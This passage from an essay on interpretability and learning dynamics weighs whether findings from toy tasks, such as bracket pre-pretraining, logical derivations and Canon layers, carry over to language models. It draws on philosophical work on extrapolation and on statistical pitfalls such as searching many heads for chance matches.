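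This result comes from transformers with two layers and four heads, trained on brackets and then on the recall task itself, with no natural text, so it doesn't show that brackets improve recall in a language model. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each artificial sequence, the benefit disappeared. When they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, accuracy fell sharply, so the benefit depends on more than the sizes of the weights. Training the network to concentrate its attention, without teaching it where to attend, did not reproduce the benefit either. These results fit the finding of Baherwani and colleagues that learning the right attention pattern is the slow part of some tasks.

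In one test, the researchers pre-pretrained a network on copying, then transferred only its attention layers and reinitialized the rest. Recall was 80 percentage points higher than when they transferred everything. The feedforward layers had apparently learned something that interfered. Hu and colleagues always transferred the whole network, which might be why their copying language did not help with English.

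Jiang and colleagues then trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on up to 10.5 billion tokens of ordinary data. Adding only 0.1 to 0.3% artificial data at the start beat standard pretraining. The models matched the standard models' loss with 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The artificial data in these comparisons consisted of examples of sorting, removing duplicates and merging lists, so the gains on text do not come from the brackets that improved recall.

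They also found that the feedforward layers accounted for more of the benefit for natural language, while attention layers mattered more for code. This finding complicates the explanation based on reused attention heads. Hu and colleagues removed only attention heads, so their experiment could not have revealed a contribution from feedforward layers. The two studies used different artificial data, and each account may be right for its own data.

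### Logical derivations and the order of learning

*Logic Before Language* tracks the effect over a much longer training run. Its artificial data are formal derivations, in which each step follows from earlier ones by one of 247 rules of logic. For example, from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F", one can derive "Q or P". The model is given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and must write the next step. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.6 billion tokens of derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of English. They compared it with a model that had no pre-pretraining, one first trained on brackets, and one first trained on sorting, merging and removing duplicates.

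By the end of training, the models had nearly the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss). It was 11.18 for the baseline, which had no pre-pretraining, 11.09 with the list tasks, and 11.07 with either brackets or derivations. The largest difference is about 0.01 in loss. But average accuracy on 17 of Liu and colleagues' short tasks was 77.3% for the baseline, 76.8% after the list tasks, 80.3% after brackets, and 87.4% after derivations. The model that began with derivations reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the baseline.

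These averages are less reliable than they look because some tasks have very few test questions. Derivations lead brackets by 7.1 percentage points, but one task has a single question, which alone can move the 17-task average by 5.9 points. Two other tasks have six questions each. The improvement in forming plurals and "-ing" forms is better supported, since it was measured on 344 items. The comparison between derivations and brackets may also be unfair to brackets. The bracket model trained on about 2.6 billion artificial tokens, nearly 90 times the amount that worked best for Hu and colleagues, and its sequences had at most 128 tokens, compared with 2,048 for derivations.

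Pre-pretraining seems to have changed the speed of learning more than the order. The baseline's order had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the derivation model's, 0.80 with the bracket model's and 0.77 with the list-task model's. The lowest correlation, 0.56, was between the bracket and derivation models. If the order stays similar from such different starting points, it probably depends largely on the English text, as Michaelov and colleagues' comparison of architectures also suggested.

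However, each correlation uses only 10 to 15 tasks. With 14 tasks, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9. Each condition also had only one full run, so nobody knows how closely two baseline runs with different seeds would agree. If they also correlated at about 0.8, there would be no evidence that pre-pretraining changed the order.

### Why a head start is weak evidence about ordinary learning

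These experiments start language models from unusual weights. Suppose that training on brackets gives a model attention heads that can find a matching symbol far back in the sequence. The model could use these heads as soon as it starts training on English. A model trained only on English might develop similar heads gradually or suddenly, or it might solve the same problem in another way. Training on brackets first could reduce the amount of English text needed by the same amount in each case, so we couldn't use that reduction to tell how a model trained only on English learns the skill.

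Training a model to merge two lists helps it learn English, possibly because it gives the network some general ability to move information between positions, which many tasks need. This benefit is little reason to think that an ordinary model learns English by first learning to merge lists.

Pre-pretraining provides some evidence of transfer in response to intervention, since an early stage of artificial data speeds up later learning in both toy networks and language models, though the correspondence is loose because the best artificial data vary with the task. The reused heads are modest evidence of transfer in mechanism. Occurrence and prevalence concern how skills develop in a model that had no artificial training, which a lower final loss after training on brackets doesn't show. A better experiment would record when induction heads form with and without pre-pretraining. If training on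 brackets made the sudden improvement in copying come earlier by supplying one of its components, as Olsson and colleagues' architectural change did, that would connect the reduction in text needed to a mechanism that ordinary models are known to learn.

### A playground for architectures

Researchers also use toy tasks to compare architectures. In 2024, Poli and colleagues introduced MAD, a suite of small tasks such as recalling, copying and compressing sequences. They reported that an architecture's scores on these tasks correlated with its loss on real text in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. This correlation can help researchers choose an architecture, but it concerns finished models and does not depend on how they acquired their skills.

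Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025), takes a different approach. Allen-Zhu regards recall and copying as too shallow to separate good architectures from bad ones, and average loss as a poor guide to reasoning. The suite has five tasks:

- Depo tests reasoning depth. The model reads links such as a→c, c→f, f→b and b→a in a long list, and has to name, for example, the third successor of a, which is b.
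- Brevo tests breadth. The model has to list everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly.
- Capo measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter when it sees each biography 100 times.
- Mano tests the use of stored knowledge with nested arithmetic modulo 23. For instance, 4 × 7 + (9 − 2) is 35, so the answer is 12.
- Lano uses context-free grammars with strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

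Allen-Zhu compared standard transformers with GLA, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, three linear models that need less compute. These models compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size instead of using standard attention. Most tests used four model sizes, with 8 or 12 layers, and three levels of difficulty. All the models had the same training budget, so the scores measure how fast an architecture learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it.

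The main product of this work is the Canon layer, which mixes a little of the three preceding positions into each position. If hₜ is the vector at position t, the layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃,

where the w's are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. These layers add less than half a percent to the parameters of a small model. They give the network information about neighbouring tokens directly, much as Olsson and colleagues did when they studied induction heads. A one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128 to copy 500 tokens, but with Canon layers a width of 16 was enough.

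On Depo, the standard transformer scored almost nothing on four-step questions, while the version with Canon layers scored over 50% on eight-step questions. Allen-Zhu attributes this to faster learning in stages, where the models learn one-step questions first, then two-step questions, and so on. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference to one-step questions but greatly sped up the later stages. Putting them only in the first block recovered just a small part of the gain, so joining neighbouring tokens at the input does not fully explain the gain.

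### Rankings that held and rankings that disappeared

To see whether these results carry over, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text.

| Finding in the toy tasks | Result on real text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers bring a transformer without position encoding up to the level of one with it | Held |
| Canon layers bring GLA up to the level of Mamba2 | Held |
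| Mamba2 falls to the level of GLA without its built-in convolution, which resembles a Canon layer | Held |
| Transformers retrieve facts from the prompt better than linear models | Held |
| Transformers chain more steps of reasoning than linear models | No model could chain two steps |
| Canon layers make a standard transformer reason two to four times as deeply | No reliable difference on benchmarks |
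| Gated DeltaNet fails at stored arithmetic and grammar without its built-in convolution | Removing it had hardly any effect |

The position encoding in the table's first row gives a transformer each token's position. The models in the fifth row had to combine statements such as "X was born in the same year as Y" with a list of three birth years. They scored between 30% and 36%, about the same as guessing.

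The rankings that held are real successes. They include one architecture that improved when a component was added and another that got worse when a similar component was removed. In these cases, the effect of intervening on the architecture transferred.

The failures are harder to interpret because changing only the seed moved some benchmark scores by 4 percentage points and others by as much as 9, which could easily hide real differences. Allen-Zhu argues that models of this size, trained on this much text, are too weak to show differences in reasoning, and that toy tasks may predict how architectures will rank as training data improve. This may be right, but if agreement with results on real text counts as support for the toy tasks while disagreement is blamed on the real experiment, no result can count against them. The claim would be testable if someone predicted which of the missing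 differences should appear with more training.

A larger follow-up has tested one of these missing differences, the advantage of Canon layers. The Hugging Face model card for *PhysicsLM4.2-8B* describes 16 models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Half are ordinary Llama models and half are versions with Canon layers, matched in size, data and learning rate. The Canon version did better in all eight comparisons, for example gaining 2% on the MMLU exam. So an advantage that was lost in the noise at 100 billion tokens appeared with ten to twenty times as much text. This makes it more plausible that noise also hides some of the other missing differences, although the release does not include Gated DeltaNet, the clearest mismatch.

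The comparison may not isolate the effect of the Canon layers. The 8-billion-parameter Canon model is configured to apply position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions. If the ordinary Llama models use the full encoding, as is standard, the two versions differ in position encoding as well as in Canon layers. In the toy tasks, reducing the position encoding helped models that had Canon layers.

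The direction of the effect has transferred better than its size. A 2% gain on a broad exam is hard to compare with a doubling of reasoning depth, and no one could have predicted the 2% from the toy results, so this evidence doesn't support the claim that the size of an effect transfers.

There is also little evidence yet that Canon layers help for the same reason in both settings. In Depo, they speed up a sequence of stages in which the model learns to chain more and more steps. The 1.3-billion-parameter models never learned to chain even two, so those stages cannot explain why Canon layers improved some of these models. A simpler possible explanation is that many English words consist of several tokens, and mixing neighbouring positions helps a model treat those tokens as a unit. Allen-Zhu's own test could help decide between these explanations. If Canon layers in the first block alone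 gave most of the benefit on real text, the toy tasks would have led to a good design for a reason that does not apply to language. If the benefit required Canon layers throughout the network, as in Depo, a common mechanism would be more likely.

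## What would justify generalizing from a toy task

Allen-Zhu could check the architecture rankings because training language models with each architecture was feasible. Toy tasks would be most valuable where nobody can afford such a check, as with the largest models. But it seems we can know that a toy task is a good guide to how a language model learns only if we already know how the language model learns, in which case we no longer need the toy task.

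The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem, the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about biology and social science. Khosrowi (2019) gives a compact version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose researchers have studied a population in which X causes Y through an intermediate step Z. To find out whether X causes Y in another population, they would want to know whether X causes Z there and Z causes Y. But if they knew both, they would already know that X causes Y there, so the original study would add nothing. For a language model, X might be more examples of a skill, Z an attention pattern that finds the relevant tokens, and Y the skill.

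### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole causal chain in the model system, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and testing them on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break them down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poisons very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans, even though nobody had traced the whole process in humans.

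The best stage to compare is a downstream bottleneck, a stage close to the outcome that every effect of the cause must pass through. If a change in the cause still has an effect there, earlier differences between the model and the target have not blocked it. In the case of Howe's false alarms, comparing only an earlier stage, the previous-token head, would have made networks that never acquired induction look like networks that do.

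The attention patching experiments in Pythia showed that inserting the right attention pattern produced most of the skill. They did not test the earlier step, whether more examples make the pattern form sooner. If the pattern starts to form well before the skill appears, a short training run could test this step by measuring attention.

Even a successful comparison supports a conclusion only about the direction of an effect, not its size. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, sets out the theorem behind Steel's method. If X promotes Y in the model system, the mechanisms there do not push in opposite directions, and at least some members of the target population have the mechanism intact, then X promotes Y in the target population. Such a comparison could support the claim that more examples make a skill appear earlier in some language models, but not the claim that twice as many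 examples halve the time.

Khosrowi doubts that the method helps much with interventions that nobody has tried. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had liver cancer, so the question was what had caused it. Predicting the effect of free bed nets on malaria is harder, because where nobody has distributed nets, no observational data can show whether people would hang them over their beds or fish with them.

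Saved checkpoints have the same limitation. Each skill had one frequency in Pythia's training text, so the checkpoints cannot show what a different frequency would have done. Researchers are better placed than aid agencies, though, because they can train a small language model on text with altered skill frequencies. They then need two inferences instead of one, from the toy task to the small model and from the small model to a large one. The second inference also needs evidence, because model size affects which rare skills a model learns. The circle remains for the large model, since nobody will retrain it just to check.

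### Causes that need support

Khosrowi distinguishes three ways in which populations can differ, and an example about class sizes makes them concrete. Suppose that the benefit of smaller classes depends on teacher quality W:

effect = b + gW,

where b is the part of the effect that does not depend on teachers and g measures how much teacher quality matters. With b = 1, g = 0.5 and W = 4, the effect is 3. In a district where W is only 2, we can correct for the difference and predict an effect of 2. But if g is −0.5 in that district, the effect is 0, and correcting for W alone gives the wrong answer. The causal path may also be missing altogether.

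Researchers can correct a toy task by adjusting the frequencies of its subtasks to resemble those in text. This does not help if the subtasks affect one another differently, for example if they compete in the toy task but support one another in text.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has emphasized that a cause usually needs supporting conditions to produce its effect. A bed net prevents malaria only if someone hangs it up properly. Similarly, long training leads to grokking when the model sees a fixed training set many times, a condition that pretraining mostly lacks.

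### What a toy model can explain

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as extremely simple and highly idealized models of phenomena. They call a toy model embedded if it belongs to a well-confirmed general theory. A model of the solar system with only the sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, which also explains how to add the other planets. An autonomous toy model does not belong to such a theory. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents of two colours occupy a grid and move when fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The agents soon separate into blocks by colour, although each would stay in a mixed neighbourhood.

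On a view associated with Cartwright, an idealized model correctly describes what a system would do without disturbing causes. Reutlinger and colleagues object that we then need to know what happens when disturbing causes are present. We can work this out for planets from Newton's laws, but we have no comparable theory for Schelling's grid model of segregation. They conclude that some autonomous models, which lack such a theory, explain only how a phenomenon could arise, whereas embedded models, which are based on one, can explain how it actually arises.

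Toy tasks for neural networks fall between Schelling's grid and the solar system. Researchers know the training rule exactly and can record every weight and gradient, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. But researchers have no general law for what happens when a network learns parity alongside thousands of other things, so most toy results are closer to Schelling's grid.

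An explanation of how something could happen is still useful, because it can refute a generalization. *Talk about toy models* argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing any real system. The parity networks disproved the idea that a flat loss means no progress, and would have done so even if they had nothing in common with language models. Only the further claim that language models also make hidden progress requires an argument for generalizing, and researchers rely on five main arguments.

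### The same architecture and optimizer

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. The toy network and the language model have the same kind of architecture and optimizer.
2. Architecture and optimizer determine how a network learns.

A toy model and a language model may learn differently even if they share an architecture and optimizer. In a standard experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, changing the scale of a network's output was enough to produce two quite different kinds of learning. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

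Toy experiments should copy the scale, learning rate, weight decay and number of passes used in pretraining, but their data would still differ from pretraining data. Michaelov and colleagues found that three different architectures trained on the same text learned in much the same order, which suggests that data matters a great deal.

Without evidence about the remaining differences, the argument is a form of what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that a result carries over unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least about the model and the target. A shared architecture is a reason to test a toy result in a language model, but only weak evidence that the result will hold there. It is better evidence about limits, because if no setting of a network's weights can perform some computation,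 changing the training text will not help.

### Recurrence in unlike settings

If a result appears with parity, modular addition and synthetic grammars, and in several kinds of network, it evidently does not depend on the details that distinguish these settings. Language models should show the same result if they also differ from the toy tasks only in details that do not matter. Simon and colleagues cite such universal behaviour across many systems as one reason to expect a theory of deep learning.

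Physics offers the best example of this kind of reasoning. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a model can explain a real system without closely resembling it if we know why the differences are irrelevant. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes their main example, a model fluid made of particles that hop around a hexagonal lattice. The model reproduces how flow varies across a pipe, even though real fluids have no such lattice. The renormalization group, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly replaces groups of neighbouring particles with averages, shows why. Systems that end up at the same fixed point under this procedure form a universality class and behave alike on a large scale. The model and real fluids belong to one such class, whose members share locality, symmetry and the conservation of certain quantities.

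Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that membership in a universality class is itself a common feature, so the account may not differ from the ordinary view that a good model shares the relevant features of its target. We don't need to settle this dispute for toy tasks, because on either view someone has to show which features matter. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* notes that without the renormalization argument, the match between lattice and fluid could be a coincidence.

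Nobody has an argument of this kind connecting parity to English. The toy tasks also differ from one another much less than they differ from text. Unlike text, they usually have one right answer, a short list of skills, and few or no parts shared between skills. Finding the same result in fifty such tasks doesn't test whether it holds when these features change. Researchers may also have chosen the tasks because they show the effect, in which case the fifty results are not independent evidence.

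The best way to justify generalizing from toy tasks is to vary the features they have in common, by adding noise, more tasks or shared parts. This has already revealed one limit, since models do not learn every synthetic grammar in stages. A result that held under all these changes would be a much better candidate for generalizing beyond toy tasks.

### Solvable settings and a theory that fails on them

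Simon and colleagues also make a case for simple settings that mathematicians can solve exactly. They compare them to the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about more complicated atoms. One example is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in succession:

f(x) = W_L … W₂ W₁ x.

A deep linear network's output is a linear function of its input, but its weights change nonlinearly during training because each matrix affects how the others change. Under suitable starting conditions, the network learns the correlations in the data one after another, from strongest to weakest. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

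However, a solvable setting isn't necessarily realistic. Another solvable approximation treats the network as linear in its weights. It predicts some aspects of generalization well, but Simon and colleagues note that it cannot describe how networks develop new internal features and that it often overestimates how much data they need. The two approximations are about equally good as mathematics, so we need experiments on realistic networks to decide which one to trust on a given question.

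They also expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". Toy tasks are small and handcrafted almost by definition. If this expectation is right, a toy network that violates the theory does not refute it for language models. A behaviour found in a toy network may likewise be a special case, so it is weak evidence about language models.

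Simon and colleagues use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to illustrate how large systems can be simpler than small ones. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of particles, and it works well for ordinary amounts of gas. But someone studying a box of three molecules would mostly see separate collisions, and could easily take these for the important facts about gases. Similarly, the sharp steps in a network with five skills are real but may have little bearing on the overall behaviour of a network with millions of skills.

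One test is to scale up the toy setup and see how the result changes. If a plateau gets shorter with each increase in width, or a delay disappears as the number of tasks increases, we should be reluctant to extend the finding to pretraining. If the result stabilizes, the case for extending it is stronger. The trend is not enough on its own, because a larger parity task is still not language.

In a footnote, Simon and colleagues mention the complementary view that any complete theory of deep learning must also cover the simplified settings. This view is compatible with the expected failures if we distinguish a complete theory from a useful approximation. A complete theory would explain both the toy task and the language model, and why the approximation works for only one of them. Until someone has such a theory, we cannot tell from a toy result alone where it applies.

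### A matching mechanism

A more specific, causal argument is that if a known mechanism produces a behaviour in the toy network and also operates in the language model, the language model should show the behaviour too. The argument assumes that nothing else in the language model blocks the mechanism or changes its effect. Steel calls anything that would do this a disrupting factor.

"The same mechanism" can refer to a representation, an algorithm or a learning process, and a match in one is weak evidence of a match in the others. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses circular representations of numbers to add, as the modular addition network does, but it failed at explicit modular addition, the task on which researchers discovered the mechanism.

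Generalizing from a toy task is better justified when the task and the language model match in the process that the conclusion is about. For induction, the architectural change that Olsson and colleagues made comes close to this, because it tested how models learn the skill and not only how a trained model performs it.

A matching mechanism may not always be necessary. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022), which calls Steel's account the best available, suggests that extrapolation may be possible without process tracing. Russo gives the example of drug trials, whose results doctors apply to other patients without comparing mechanisms. Similarly, an architecture ranking that has held up in many comparisons can be useful even if nobody knows why it holds, though it gives little guidance when conditions change.

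### A prediction of something not yet observed

A theory built on toy tasks gains support when it correctly predicts a new result in language models. How much it gains depends on how likely that result would have been if the theory were false. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if it is false).

Suppose we give a theory a 20% chance of applying to language models, and it predicts that models learn common skills before rare ones. We would expect this with probability 0.95 if the theory applies and 0.8 if it doesn't, since almost any theory of learning implies it. If the prediction turns out to be correct, our confidence rises from 20% to only about 23%. Now suppose the theory instead predicts that a numerical exponent will fall within a narrow range. We might give this a probability of 0.6 if the theory applies, allowing for measurement error,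 and 0.05 if it doesn't. A correct prediction would raise our confidence from 20% to 75%.

How probable a result would be if a theory were false depends on the rival theories, and researchers may not have thought of the best ones. Gu and colleagues predicted how the frequency threshold for learning facts changes with model size. Even a perfect match would not have distinguished their packing theory from the quantization model, because both imply the same relation.

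Every science has rival theories nobody has thought of, but a run of surprising successes can still support a theory if the successes differ in kind, because they would be hard to explain if the theory were badly wrong. Ten predictions about loss curves may all succeed for one reason unrelated to the proposed mechanism. A prediction about the effect of changing the training data is usually a better test.

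### Two toy models with the same loss curve

Suppose two toy models of how a language model learns are both fitted to the same training run. In the independent model, the network practises every skill from the beginning and masters each one after 3 million examples. In the chain model, the network cannot begin to learn a skill until it has mastered the previous one.

Suppose the text requires a skill once every 10,000 tokens. In the independent model, the network masters it after 3 million examples, which takes 30 billion tokens. In the chain model, the network masters the previous skill at 28 billion tokens and then needs 200,000 examples of this one, which takes another 2 billion tokens, for the same total of 30 billion. We can choose the numbers for every other skill in the same way, so that both models predict the same total loss and the same learning curve for each skill. If the chain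 runs from common skills to rare ones, both also predict that the network learns common skills first.

Now suppose someone triples the frequency of this one skill.

| | Original text | Skill three times as frequent | Previous skill removed from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 30 billion tokens | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Chain model | 30 billion tokens | 28.7 billion | Never learned |

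The two models' predictions for the effect of tripling the frequency differ by almost 19 billion tokens. Even better loss measurements from the original run could not tell the models apart, because both predict exactly the same loss for that run. Russo raises the general form of this problem against Steel, noting that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distributions.

Looking inside the network might help distinguish the two models. The independent model implies that after 20 billion tokens the network has had two thirds of the practice it needs, so a good progress measure could detect some change. In the chain model, the network has not started on the skill by then. Comparative process tracing is a natural method to use here because this is where the two accounts differ.

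Both predictions could also fail if the intervention changes the causal relations they rely on. Steel calls such an intervention structure-altering. With three times as many examples, the network might memorize common instances of the skill and no longer need the previous skill. The Lucas critique describes a similar problem in economics, where a model that forecasts well under one policy fails under another because people change how they make decisions. Testing several frequencies would help show whether the network changes its method at some point.

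### The toy task inside pretraining

The fifth argument uses experiments that inject a task into a language model's real pretraining, such as those in OLMo models. If the injected task shows the toy result, the result holds in a large network with a realistic optimizer and competition from ordinary text. Natural skills should show it too if they behave like the injected task. This avoids much of the extrapolator's circle because the evidence comes from a language model.

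The network is now realistic, but the injected task is still a toy, and natural skills may not behave like it. Because the task is usually unrelated to the surrounding text, frequency could matter much more for learning it than for most of what a model learns.

Researchers could narrow this gap with a series of increasingly natural tasks. They might start by comparing arbitrary tokens with hidden values, then compare the sizes of invented countries described in ordinary sentences, then compare real countries. At each step, they would use the previous results to predict how frequent the examples must be for the model to learn the task. If the predictions held all the way to real countries, generalizing to other natural comparisons would require little extrapolation. If the predictions first failed when the tasks began to share words with ordinary text, the researchers would know that this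 difference mattered.

Making tasks more realistic also makes them harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents based on demographic data. It is far less idealized than Schelling's grid, but too complicated to understand as easily. A series of increasingly realistic tasks keeps the simple version available for comparison.

### Searching until the phenomenon appears

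Any of these arguments can fail because of how researchers chose their evidence. A large model contains many heads, neurons and directions, and someone who looks through enough of them will find a match to almost any toy mechanism. Suppose that a model has 1,000 attention heads and each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test by accident. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

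If the researcher repeats the search for each of 91 tasks, about 57 will have a matching head by chance alone. Real heads are not independent, so the exact number would differ, but the risk of chance matches remains.

Researchers can prevent much of this by writing down, before they look at the results, the skill, the measure, the threshold and the range of training steps in which they expect a change. If they cannot say beforehand which attention head will matter, they can choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another. Howe's geometric measure shows why a separate test is useful. It seemed to predict grokking but then failed a confirmation test.

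Researchers also need a random sample of skills to learn how common a phenomenon is. Russo notes that "external validity" can mean generalizing from a sample to a larger population or to a different population. A random sample helps researchers do the first, generalizing from some of a model's skills to the rest. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen skills showed abrupt learning, the share among all the model's skills would probably be between 7% and 20%. If none of 60 did, the share would probably be below 5%.

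Without a list of skills to sample from, researchers can sample tokens from a corpus, but common skills will then dominate the sample. A result that holds for most tokens may not hold for most skills, so researchers should state whether they sampled tokens or skills.

Training a model with many seeds shows which results are typical of the model and which are particular to one run. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, so claims that a skill always appears need more runs than that. More seeds don't make up for testing few skills, though. Ten runs tested on four prompts produce forty learning curves, but those curves are evidence about only four prompts.

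Finally, researchers need to report the searches that found nothing. If twenty groups look for a toy phenomenon that does not occur in language models, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to find it. Readers who see only that result will be misled, even if the group made no mistake. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for claims about models' internal workings to be falsifiable and reproducible. Meeting that standard would require knowing about the failed searches.

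A failure to generalize is informative only if researchers agreed beforehand on what would count as one. For the architecture rankings, they could specify a model size, a number of training tokens and a minimum difference between architectures. A smaller difference would then count against the toy task.
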